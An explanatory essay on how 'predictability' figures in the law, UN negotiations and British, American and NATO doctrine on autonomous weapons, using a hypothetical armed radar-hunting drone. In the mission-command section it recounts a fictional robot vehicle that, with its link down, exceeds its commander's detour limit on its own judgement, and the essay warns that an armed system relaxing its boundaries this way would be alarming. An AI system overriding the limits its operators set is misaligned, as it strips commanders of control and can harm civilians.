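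The lawyers can also approve the aircraft with conditions. If the tests took place over farmland, they could approve it for use there and prohibit its use in mountains or near towns. Poor predictability in one setting would then limit where the weapon may be used without making it unlawful everywhere.

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one, or uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. A common example of a weapon that cannot be directed is the V-2 rocket of the Second World War, which German crews could aim at a city but not at a factory. A contagious germ would have effects that cannot be limited.

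The warhead's effects are easy to limit, because engineers know its blast radius. The phrase "specific military objective" is harder to apply, because the commander has chosen a type of target and not a particular radar. SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that some people accept a class of targets as a specific objective, while others read the phrase more narrowly. The aircraft's route doesn't matter under either reading. If a class is enough, the commander has directed the attack properly as long as the aircraft can tell radars from everything else. Under the narrower reading, sending the aircraft into an area with an unknown number of radars could be indiscriminate even if the aircraft never made a mistake.

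Article 57 sets out precautions for the people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. This second rule requires them to foresee the attack's effects, and lawyers judge compliance by what they knew or should have known at the time.

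A pilot can verify a target by looking at it before bombing, but a commander who launches an autonomous aircraft can't look at a target the aircraft will pick later. Sari (2026) argues that people can't fully meet the duty to verify when they activate such a weapon. Some of the checking then has to happen in flight, by the operator or by the software. The Protocol's duties fall on people, so a check by software helps the commander only if the commander has good reason to trust it.

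A different problem is that expected harm depends on when the attack begins. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 90% chance that the radar is on open farmland, where a strike would kill no civilians, and a 10% chance that it is beside the village, where a strike would kill about 20. If the attack begins at take-off, the expected harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2 deaths. If each strike is a separate attack, the expected harm is either 0 or 20, and nobody knows which until the aircraft has found the radar. A commander might judge that two deaths would not be excessive for opening a gap in the enemy's air defences but that 20 would be. Lawyers disagree about which moment counts as the start. The commander can avoid the question by forbidding attacks within a kilometre of the village, which reduces the expected deaths to zero but lets the radar survive if it is there.

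Article 57 also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The operator can do this until the enemy jams the link. The Protocol doesn't prohibit weapons that nobody can recall, such as artillery shells, but the longer nobody can intervene, the more the commander has to foresee at launch. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, whereas the aircraft flies for two hours, and in that time a column of refugees could stop beside the radar.

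### States outside the Protocol

The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey are among the states that have not joined the Protocol. The United States and Turkey are the only NATO members outside it. Israel makes the radar-hunting Harpy, and Turkey and India have bought it, so three of the states most familiar with this kind of weapon are not bound by treaty to follow any of the three articles.

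Customary law still binds states that have not joined Additional Protocol I. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law. These include a ban on indiscriminate attacks and the core duties of precaution, although states argue about the exact wording. It is much less certain whether customary law includes a duty to review new weapons. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol, but it does so under its own rules and could change them.

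These differences came up when the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons met in September 2026. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of one day's talks, the US delegate pointed out that delegations hold different legal views and belong to different treaties. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record the next day that its acceptance of the group's text did not make the rules in it settled customary law. It added that each state should conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations.

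### The Red Cross test and the case against it

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states expressly ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. This test, too, concerns effects, so the search aircraft could pass it even if it took a route nobody expected.

The ICRC's test is stricter than Article 51(4) in one respect. Suppose the aircraft attacked only radars in 10,000 realistic trials, but no engineer can explain how its neural network distinguishes a radar from a clinic's mast. A lawyer applying Article 51(4) could rely on the trials, but the ICRC's test would also require someone to explain the result, at least "sufficiently". This requirement is useful because an engineer who knows why the network ignores masts can say whether a new type of mast would confuse it.

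Russia takes the opposite view. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that Russia saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The British defence ministry gave a similar answer to the House of Lords in 2024. The argument is strong for weapons whose effects nobody can limit, because Article 51(4) already prohibits attacks with them and a new ban would duplicate that prohibition.

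A related objection is that no weapon is perfectly predictable. Suppose half of a gun's shells land within 100 m of the aim point. If the misses follow the usual bell curve, the chance that a shell lands more than *r* metres away is:

2^−(*r*/100)²

That gives 1 in 16 for 200 m and 1 in 512 for 300 m. The gunner can't say where the next shell will fall but knows how quickly the risk drops with distance, and the law allows the gunner to fire.

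The example shows that requiring perfect prediction would be absurd. It doesn't show that existing law is enough, because the gun and the aircraft fail in different ways. Shells scatter around a point that a person chose, while the aircraft can mistakenly strike anything in the box that resembles a radar. A clinic 25 km from the real radar is therefore safe from the gun but not from the aircraft. Testers can estimate the rate of such mistakes too, but neither the Protocol nor the ICRC's test specifies an acceptable rate.

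The two sides may disagree less about which weapons are unlawful than about what a state must demonstrate before using a weapon. States now reach their own conclusions, usually in secret. An explicit rule on prediction would give other governments and courts a standard to hold a state to, even if they still had to argue about what "sufficiently" means.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) partly concedes the critics' point, since it describes the predictability clause in a UN draft as a way to implement the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. But the ICRC also asks for rules that go beyond existing law, including a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people. Another proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus that carried soldiers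 in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon, but a military radar is very unlikely to switch to civilian use. The armed search aircraft is therefore one of the easier cases, provided it can recognise its targets.

### "Predictable" in the UN talks

The expert group's 2019 report listed predictability, reliability, explainability and self-adaptation among the potential characteristics of these weapons that might need clarification. The list didn't specify whether autonomous weapons are typically predictable, or whether they should be.

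The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of 18 December 2025, uses the word "anticipated" five times and never uses "predict", "foresee" or "reliable". One clause prohibits the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. Under another, states should ensure that the people responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. This is more precise than NATO's "potentially unpredictable" because it specifies who has to anticipate what.

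According to the ICRC's paper, paragraph 39(c) of the draft report that the Chair circulated in July 2026 required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". Paragraph 32 banned the use of weapons with effects that nobody can anticipate and limit. Paragraph 39(c) was the closest the talks came to a rule about the machine's actions, but it didn't cover navigation, so the search aircraft could still have wandered around the box as long as people could foresee what it would attack.

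On 3 September the Chair told the group that some delegations did not regard terminology in paragraph 39 as agreed terms in the law of war, or as having a shared interpretation. He didn't name the delegations or the terms, but "predictable" was probably one of the terms. The same day the US delegate asked the group to state legal principles accurately and to mark clearly anything that wasn't one. That would fit an objection to "predictable", but the delegate didn't mention the word. The Chair kept the paragraph and added an explanation of its concepts. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability.

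The group adopted its final report on 4 September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog under the title *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), law professor Rain Liivoja writes that the experts repeatedly considered "adequately predictable" but failed to agree on it, and that national policies on military AI largely avoid the term. Presenting the report the week after its adoption, the Chair described a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

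| Text | "Predictable" or "reliable" | What people must be able to foresee or understand |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' report, 2019 | Predictability and reliability, in a list of potential characteristics | No requirement attached to the list |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | Neither | Effects in attack |
| Draft report, July 2026 | Both, in paragraph 39(c) | Effects in attack, and how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets |
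| Final report, September 2026 | No agreement on "adequately predictable" | Use and anticipated effects, in the Chair's summary |

### The 2026 definition and the November conference

The report's working definition does not include predictability either. Paragraph 25, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with fatal results, without intervention by its operator. Like the US directive, the definition sets no minimum level of sophistication.

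Before the group adopted the paragraph, the Chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It covers a system that selects which objects to attack, even if people chose the category of target. The armed search aircraft, which is set to attack any air-defence radar in the box, is clearly included. The Chair distinguished such a category from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves. The US directive makes a similar distinction.

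Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, but the final wording only requires them to operate together. *EJIL: Talk!* points out that this has an odd consequence for weapons reviews. Suppose the aircraft receives bearings from a coastguard ship on one flight and from a satellite on the next. The weapon's components then change between flights, and it may be impossible to list them in advance. Article 36 might require lawyers to review the ship's receiver, even though it is not a weapon. *EJIL: Talk!* says it is unclear whether the experts intended this. The Chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

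The report went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November 2026. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for such a treaty. But the conference decides by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that on the last night Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Early on Saturday 21 November, states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

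Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to both Russia and the United States. Løvold, who favours a treaty, says both countries weakened the text during the week but names only Russia in the final dispute over "negotiate". 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that drafting will continue until 2028 and that the experts will recommend whether the text should bind states. The delegations that wanted "adequately predictable" can therefore propose it again, though the same opponents can still block it.

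### A weapon that has changed since its review

Weapons that keep learning in service are the hardest case for all these rules. Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon, but the Protocol doesn't specify how much a weapon must change to become new. Suppose lawyers approve the armed search aircraft, and its software then adjusts itself after every mission. The airframe, warhead and learning program stay the same. The lawyers would have to review the aircraft after each flight if every adjustment made it a new weapon. But if no adjustment did, their approval could cover an aircraft that behaves quite differently from the one they examined.

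The December 2025 rolling text has two provisions on this. The first calls on states to ensure that a weapon can't significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The second calls on them to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. The first would leave out many changes. For example, an aircraft could gradually learn to classify more kinds of signal as radar while its mission parameters, such as its area, deadline and permitted type of target, stayed the same. The second would cover this if a change that the software makes to itself counts as a modification and someone detects it.

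Small changes in a system's error rate are hard to notice. Suppose that at the time of the review the aircraft mistakes a clinic's mast for a radar in 0.1% of encounters, and that this rate rises by a fifth after each mission. After ten missions it is 0.1% × 1.2¹⁰, or about 0.62%, six times the rate the lawyers accepted. If engineers must call the lawyers back whenever the rate rises by half, they will call after the third mission if they compare each version with the one the lawyers reviewed, but never if they compare it with the previous version, because each rise is only a fifth. They would also need a lot of data. With 20,000 stored recordings of masts, they could expect about 20 mistakes from the reviewed version and 35 from the version after three missions, a large enough difference to notice.

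*Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026) calls for continuous legal review of materially modified systems. The UN Chair also adopted "material" in the September draft because he found words such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous, but "material" is hardly clearer without a figure attached. Lawyers could sensibly approve the learning method together with a range of behaviour, such as a maximum rate of mistakes. They would review the weapon again if it left that range, because their evidence would no longer describe it. Freezing the software before release would avoid this problem.

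In the meantime, Article 57 covers part of the gap because it applies to every attack, whether or not the weapon is new. Suppose a commander knows that the aircraft has changed since its tests and sends it into a box with a clinic without checking how it now responds to masts. That commander has probably not taken all feasible precautions, even if the lawyers' approval is still formally valid.

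## How does doctrine apply the definitions to command and control?

Britain's air power doctrine gives unpredictability as a reason commanders will not want fully autonomous weapons. American policy allows autonomous weapons if tests show that they work as expected and, in most cases, senior officials approve them. In both countries, people set a machine's limits before it starts. The two approaches differ over a weapon that stays within its limits but still acts in ways its commander did not expect.

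### Britain's argument from unpredictability

The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Air Power* (2022), the edition of JDP 0-30 that adopted NATO's two definitions, adds the ministry's own explanation that an automated system can carry out complicated tasks but can't make complex decisions, while an autonomous system can decide on a course of action "without depending on human oversight and control". That phrase is carried over from Britain's 2017 definition and does not appear in NATO's.

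The ministry then describes fully autonomous weapons as systems "with no human involvement at all" and says that none exist. It thinks "rational commanders and politicians" are unlikely to want them, because the unpredictability of their decisions could limit the decisions people can make. It adds that narratives and information increasingly matter in conflict, which makes governments more reluctant to hand over control of lethal force. Presumably, footage of one mistaken strike could harm a government more than destroying the target would help it.

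The central sentence seems to use "automated" by mistake. It refers to the "inherent unpredictability" of a "fully automated" system's decision-making, but the ministry itself says that an automated system has a predictable outcome and can't make complex decisions. The argument works only if "automated" is changed to "autonomous". Even then, it makes a stronger claim than NATO, which describes autonomous systems as only "potentially" unpredictable.

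The argument also depends mostly on the definition of "fully autonomous". A commander who sends a weapon somewhere is involved in its use, so no weapon that a commander employs can entirely lack human involvement. The armed search aircraft is not fully autonomous in this sense, because people choose its search box, deadline and type of target. But the next paragraph of the doctrine states, without the word "fully", that Britain has no "armed autonomous aircraft systems" and does not plan to develop any. The armed search aircraft meets NATO's definition of "autonomous", so this statement rules it out, although the argument about unpredictability was about a different kind of weapon.

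The ministry classes all British uncrewed aircraft as automated to varying degrees. It promises that British weapons will always be under human control, and points out that even when a weapon runs in an automatic mode, a person has helped set its parameters. Setting parameters is a weak safeguard by itself, since a soldier who lays a mine also sets its parameters.

### Closed airspace and missed radars

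Unpredictable actions limit a commander, mainly because other people have to keep out of the way. Suppose helicopters need to cross the search box. The waypoint aircraft searches one 200 km² strip at a time, spending 15 minutes on each, so controllers can leave the other seven strips open. Over eight legs they close 200 × 0.25 × 8 = 400 km²-hours of airspace. The autonomous search aircraft could turn anywhere, so they would have to close all 1,600 km² for two hours, which is 3,200 km²-hours, or eight times as much.

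Also requiring the aircraft to stay above 1,500 m removes most of this drawback, because the helicopters can then pass underneath at any time without their pilots needing to know its route.

Unpredictable outcomes are harder to plan around. A commander holding strike aircraft on the ground until the radar is found needs to know the radar's position and has little use for the search aircraft's route. Suppose the waypoint aircraft finds the radar on 40% of missions and the autonomous one on 60%. The autonomous aircraft then gives the commander more freedom because the strike can go ahead more often, even though its search route is less predictable. Two autonomous aircraft searching independently would find the radar on 1 − 0.4² = 84% of missions, but the commander would have to obtain a second aircraft.

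Once the aircraft carries a warhead, its actions and outcomes are harder to separate. The route determines when it reaches a radar and, if there are several, which one it hits first. An explosion at minute 20 could warn the enemy about a strike planned for minute 110. The commander could forbid attacks before minute 100, but would lose the chance to destroy a radar that shuts down at minute 60.

The British argument is persuasive for weapons whose choice of target or timing could disrupt a wider plan. It is much less persuasive as a general claim about unpredictable decisions, because limits on height, area and time can let a commander plan without knowing what the machine will do next.

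### British documents since 2022

Later British documents are less strict about unpredictability. JSP 936 does not require a reliable system to be entirely predictable, and it comes close to saying that commanders can accept unpredictable actions if the results are dependable.

The Royal Air Force has also changed its vocabulary. The 2022 doctrine described every British uncrewed aircraft as automated to some degree. In 2024 the RAF published a strategy for "autonomous collaborative platforms", uncrewed aircraft that operate alongside crewed ones. The first of these, StormShroud, entered service in 2025. It carries a jammer that helps to hide crewed fighters from enemy radar, and no warhead, so it is consistent with the statement that Britain has no armed autonomous aircraft. The strategy also doesn't contradict the argument about rational commanders, which covered only weapons with no human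 involvement. But a reader of the 2022 doctrine might have expected the RAF to avoid aircraft it called autonomous, and it now wants them.

### American duties: "as anticipated"

The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems bases its definitions on who selects the target and addresses prediction separately, through duties. The Department of Defense's 2023 text requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. Testers of the armed search aircraft would therefore need people to play the enemy, watch how the aircraft behaves and move the decoys in response, rather than leave them in a fixed layout.

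"As anticipated" applies to how the weapon functions, so an unexpected turn does not by itself breach the directive. If the department expects the aircraft to search by an unforeseen route and attack only radars, an aircraft that does so is functioning as anticipated. The directive does not specify how detailed the expectations must be, so testers and officials have to decide.

Second, the weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Suppose the armed aircraft may attack only until 07:55, and at 07:54 it detects a radar 5 km away. At 160 km/h it needs almost two minutes to get there, so it must break off or get more time from the operator. If the enemy has jammed the radio link, it must break off.

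The weapon must also be robust enough to minimise failures, which the directive defines broadly enough to include those caused by decoys, jamming and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". An aircraft that uses its warhead on a decoy has therefore failed, even if its software has no fault. The department asks commanders and designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, rather than to seek the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking anything.

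All of these weapons must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not define the phrase, but Just Security interprets it as not requiring constant control by an operator, so a commander could exercise the judgement before launch by choosing the box, the target types and the timing. The directive's rules for the operator's controls are more practical. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, because an operator who wrongly believes that the aircraft will request approval before attacking can't exercise much judgement.

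### Which weapons need senior approval

Many autonomous weapons must pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before the forces field it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. At the first review, the officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second, they check that tests have shown engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

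The exemptions depend on how the forces intend to use a weapon. The table shows how they apply to versions of the search aircraft and to a ship's close-in gun.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search aircraft that only reports | No | The directive does not cover unarmed platforms |
| Armed, and an operator selects each radar | No, if it has no other mode | It is semi-autonomous |
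| Armed, and it attacks any radar in the box, with an abort button | Yes | Supervision exempts a weapon only when it is defending something |
| It chooses which radars to jam and has no warhead | Probably not | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment is exempt |
| Close-in gun that the crew can stop | No | It defends a crewed ship against sudden attacks |

The gun and the armed aircraft can both attack without anyone's approval, but only the aircraft needs the reviews. Predictability may be part of the reason, although the directive does not give this as a reason. The gun's crew know that it will fire only at things approaching their ship, whereas the aircraft's targets could be anywhere in an area of 1,600 km².

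An approval covers a particular use. A variant needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials considered. Commanders in the field need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. For example, a commander would need approval to set up a defensive gun to attack passing boats on its own.

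Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters that the directive doesn't ban any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The deputy secretary can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, a law for the 2026 fiscal year now requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the waiver will last.

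The public learns much less about the reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Just Security found no reports that the US military has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no direct official denial. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge whether the reviews are strict or a formality.

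### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House memorandum that ordered a new version of the directive assigned this to the "Secretary of War". The Department of Defense has used Department of War as a secondary name since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives, and controllable if they can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Neither definition requires anyone to foresee the machine's steps, so the search aircraft could satisfy both, at least until it loses its radio link.

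People drew opposite conclusions from the memorandum. A week after its date, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to ask the defence secretary how the department would reduce the risks of a rapid update if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, thought the memorandum was more careful than the administration's earlier policy, partly because it calls for rigorous testing. The text supports both readings, since it also requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" without listing them.

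The department does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline, so the effect on the duties and exemptions is still unknown. It could have revised the directive without releasing it, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex.

Congress may settle some of these questions first. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the existing reviews into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific by requiring systems to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. It would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses,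 which could show how often these weapons behave in ways their testers did not anticipate.

Read strictly, the supervision requirement would exclude a weapon built to work without a data link, such as a radar-hunting drone that operators cannot recall after launch. The 2023 directive allows officials to approve such a weapon. The draft would also keep the Pentagon's test office in charge of checking that systems work "as anticipated", but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave too few people to carry out the stricter testing.

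The department is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a mission statement about "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The command would presumably handle many remotely piloted drones, which would not count as autonomous under the department's own directive.

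### NATO's principles and its targeting process

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in its 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They resemble the five principles the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, and neither list includes predictability.

The principle of governability bears most directly on command. Under both lists, people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, which is different from unpredicted behaviour. The operator may not have predicted that the search aircraft would turn toward a faint signal, but the planner intended the software to follow signals. If the aircraft mistakes a clinic's mast for a radar, the behaviour is unintended, even if engineers had predicted one such mistake in every thousand encounters. The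 operator should stop the aircraft in the second case but not in the first, although both may look like the same sudden turn on the map display.

NATO's six-phase targeting process shows where people make the decisions. The commander sets objectives, staff identify and study possible targets, and planners match weapons to them. The commander then approves the targets and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the missions, and staff assess the results. This process is called deliberate targeting and is used for targets known in advance. In dynamic targeting, people find a target during an operation and quickly take it through similar steps.

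The armed search aircraft fits neither method well. It identifies its target during the mission, after the commander has approved the attack, so before approval, staff have to study every place where a radar might be. For a single known radar, they might examine everything within 1 km, an area of about 3 km². For the aircraft, they have to consider the whole box, which is about 500 times larger. They would probably mark the village, the clinic and other places to avoid, and accept knowing less about the rest.

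Having a person approve each target during the flight would restore the usual order only if that person had time to check. Critics at a Washington hearing warned that AI targeting might outpace human checking (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If software proposes 30 targets an hour and a careful check takes ten minutes, one officer can check only six of them. The commander would then need five officers to check them all, or would have to slow the software down or accept less careful checks.

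### Turning "defined parameters" into orders

NATO's definition doesn't specify the parameters, so the commander's staff have to set them. Australian officers have little formal guidance for setting them, and The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, offers units five draft procedures for AI targeting while they wait for official ones. Rules of engagement are a commander's instructions about when military units may use force. Orders for the armed search aircraft might look like this.

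| Parameter | Possible order | What the aircraft does at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Stay in the box and above 1,500 m; attack nothing within 1 km of the village | Turns back at the edge; reports a radar near the village without attacking |
| Time | Search from 06:00 to 08:00; attack only from 07:40 to 07:55 | Reports any radar it finds outside the attack period; goes home at 08:00 |
| Target list | Attack two named types of radar; never attack the clinic or its mast | Circles and asks if a signal is a poor match |
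| Rules of engagement | Attack without asking only if the radar is transmitting | Asks for approval if the radar has gone silent |
| Recall | Return on command; disarm after three minutes without a link | Continues to search but can't rearm itself |

None of the rows specifies the aircraft's route, so the operator can't predict which valley it will search first. The operator does know that it won't attack anything at 07:00.

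The time limit in the last row is hard to choose. Suppose the government agrees to a ceasefire, and the link fails just before the operator sends the recall. The aircraft stays armed for three more minutes, in which it can fly 8 km and attack a radar. With a limit of 30 seconds, it could fly only 1.3 km. But the enemy could then disarm it by jamming the link for 30 seconds, and a hill that blocked the signal for that long would disarm it too. The best limit depends on how likely a ceasefire is and how much the commander needs the radar destroyed, so an engineer shouldn't choose it alone.

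Orders can also conflict. If the aircraft runs low on fuel and the shortest way home crosses the village, a human pilot would probably work out without instructions whether avoiding the village matters more than saving the aircraft. The software will follow the programmer's default unless someone ranks the orders before take-off.

### Mission command with a machine

Armies already have a way to manage subordinates whose actions they can't predict. Under mission command, a commander explains the purpose and the desired result, sets limits, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. The practice goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, and NATO now treats it as its overall philosophy of command. An autonomous system, as NATO defines it, looks like such a subordinate.

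Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) develop the comparison in *Meaningful Human Command*. They argue that the popular idea of "meaningful human control" over weapons leads people to supervise machines too closely and depends on radio links that an enemy can cut. They want commanders to delegate to machines as they do to junior officers. They consider it impossible in some circumstances to predict each of a machine's actions, and want designers and commanders to shape its decisions through constraints and preferences instead. They still expect the machine to behave predictably given its situation.

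They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle first slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, but it takes the detour anyway because the commander's purpose was to save the soldier. The commander approves the decision when contact returns.

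Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well, and for an ambulance it probably is. The same behaviour would be alarming in a weapon. If the armed search aircraft lost its link and relaxed its own boundary because the purpose was to destroy the radar, it would no longer be acting "within defined parameters". Under the American directive, it would have to stop the engagement if it could neither complete it within the commander's limits nor reach the operator. The gap in the story is in the order, which specifies when the vehicle should report but not what it should do if nobody answers. A commander could add that instruction in one sentence, but it should be different for an ambulance than for a bomb.

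The comparison also has flaws that better orders can't fix. Commanders can foresee roughly what a trusted captain will do because they have trained together, read the same doctrine and learned from the same mistakes. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines. A commander can gain confidence in a machine by watching it work, but the machine does not trust the commander in return. Watching can also mislead. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following one sergeant because of a quirk in its software, while the soldiers conclude that it has grown fond of him. A platoon that believed this would predict the vehicle's behaviour correctly until somebody changed the data behind the quirk.

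A good subordinate also questions orders, as a human scout would if the strike aircraft turned for home. Engineers can program the search aircraft to question its orders in situations they have anticipated, as the robot ambulance's 5% rule does. But mission command is most valuable in situations nobody anticipated, where the machine has no rule to trigger a question. Orders to a machine therefore have to include much more than orders to a captain, which reduces the advantage of delegating.

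Answerability is the hardest difference to remove. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. His snipers reported enemy movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. Their fire hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. Ramos readily admits that his case shows human judgement can fail even with good information. He thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat.

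A machine can't take responsibility in this way, so responsibility has to stay with people. Hepworth and colleagues argue that it always does, because a chain of human decisions leads to every deployment. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody would be responsible, but it doesn't settle how to divide the responsibility. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether a commander who approved an attack on a tank formation would answer for unlawful strikes by a drone swarm after the tanks had scattered. When a captain misuses the freedom that mission command gives, an inquiry can question both the captain and the commander. With the search aircraft, it can question the commander who set the box, the officials who approved the weapon and the engineers who trained it, and each may reasonably say they did not choose the target.

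## Should unpredictability be part of the definition?

Unpredictability is a poor test of whether a system is autonomous, because the result depends on who is doing the predicting, but it is still worth recording. Some scholars still want definitions to include the capacity to learn, which often makes systems unpredictable. Others object that adopting such a definition would settle questions of law and control before anyone has debated them.

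### What NATO's phrase does

The entry for "autonomous" in NATO's database includes a warning that the system may do something nobody foresaw. British air power doctrine reproduces the entry, so the warning also reaches officers who never open the database. But "potentially unpredictable" is too vague to act on. A helicopter pilot who has to cross the search box, for example, needs to know that the search aircraft will stay above 1,500 m. The warning has also become stronger in use, since the same British doctrine refers to "inherent unpredictability", without "potentially".

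The phrase does not mark the point at which inspectors can no longer certify software rule by rule, though supporters could argue that it does. Inspectors could not certify a trained signal recogniser this way, even though adding one to the waypoint aircraft would leave its route just as foreseeable. A hand-written route planner could pass the same inspection and still choose routes that nobody expected.

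The phrase is more useful for excluding ordinary automation. JAPCC's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a web page from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, has a definition much like Besser and Göge's but without unpredictability: the capability to accomplish a pre-defined mission without further human interaction or supervision. The waypoint aircraft has that capability, and so does a washing machine. JAPCC grades systems from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous, according to abilities such as sensing and planning, but the grades don't exclude anything. A definition therefore needs a clause that excludes the washing machine, but that clause doesn't have to be about unpredictability. Canada's requirement that a system compose its own course of action excludes both the aircraft and the washing machine, however predictable they are.

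### Putting adaptation in the definition

Taddeo and Blanchard propose a definition that includes a cause of unpredictability instead of unpredictability itself. They define an autonomous weapon system as an artificial agent that, at a minimum, can change its own internal states to achieve a goal in a changing environment without another agent's direct intervention. It "may also be endowed with some abilities for changing its own transition rules". People deploy it to exert kinetic force against an object or a person, and it can identify, select or attack the target without another agent's intervention. A human may be in, on or out of the loop.

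An internal state is the system's configuration at a given moment, and a transition rule determines how one state leads to the next. The search aircraft's state includes the strips it has covered and the bearings it has taken. When the aircraft registers a signal, the rule updates the state and sets a new route. With fixed software, the rule stays the same while the state changes throughout the flight. An aircraft that adjusts itself after each mission also changes the rule.

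Taddeo and Blanchard accept that a weapon can work without adapting, as when a sensor detects an incoming object and triggers a gun. But they argue that armed forces are replacing such rule-based systems with AI, and that a definition without adaptation hides the source of the hardest questions: whether people can predict and trust the weapon, who is responsible for what it does, and whether lawyers can review it properly. They quote a 2017 UNIDIR report, which pointed out that a system that keeps learning in use is no longer the one people verified. The same adaptation that makes a weapon unpredictable could also provide its main benefit, the ability to cope with complex, fast-moving situations.

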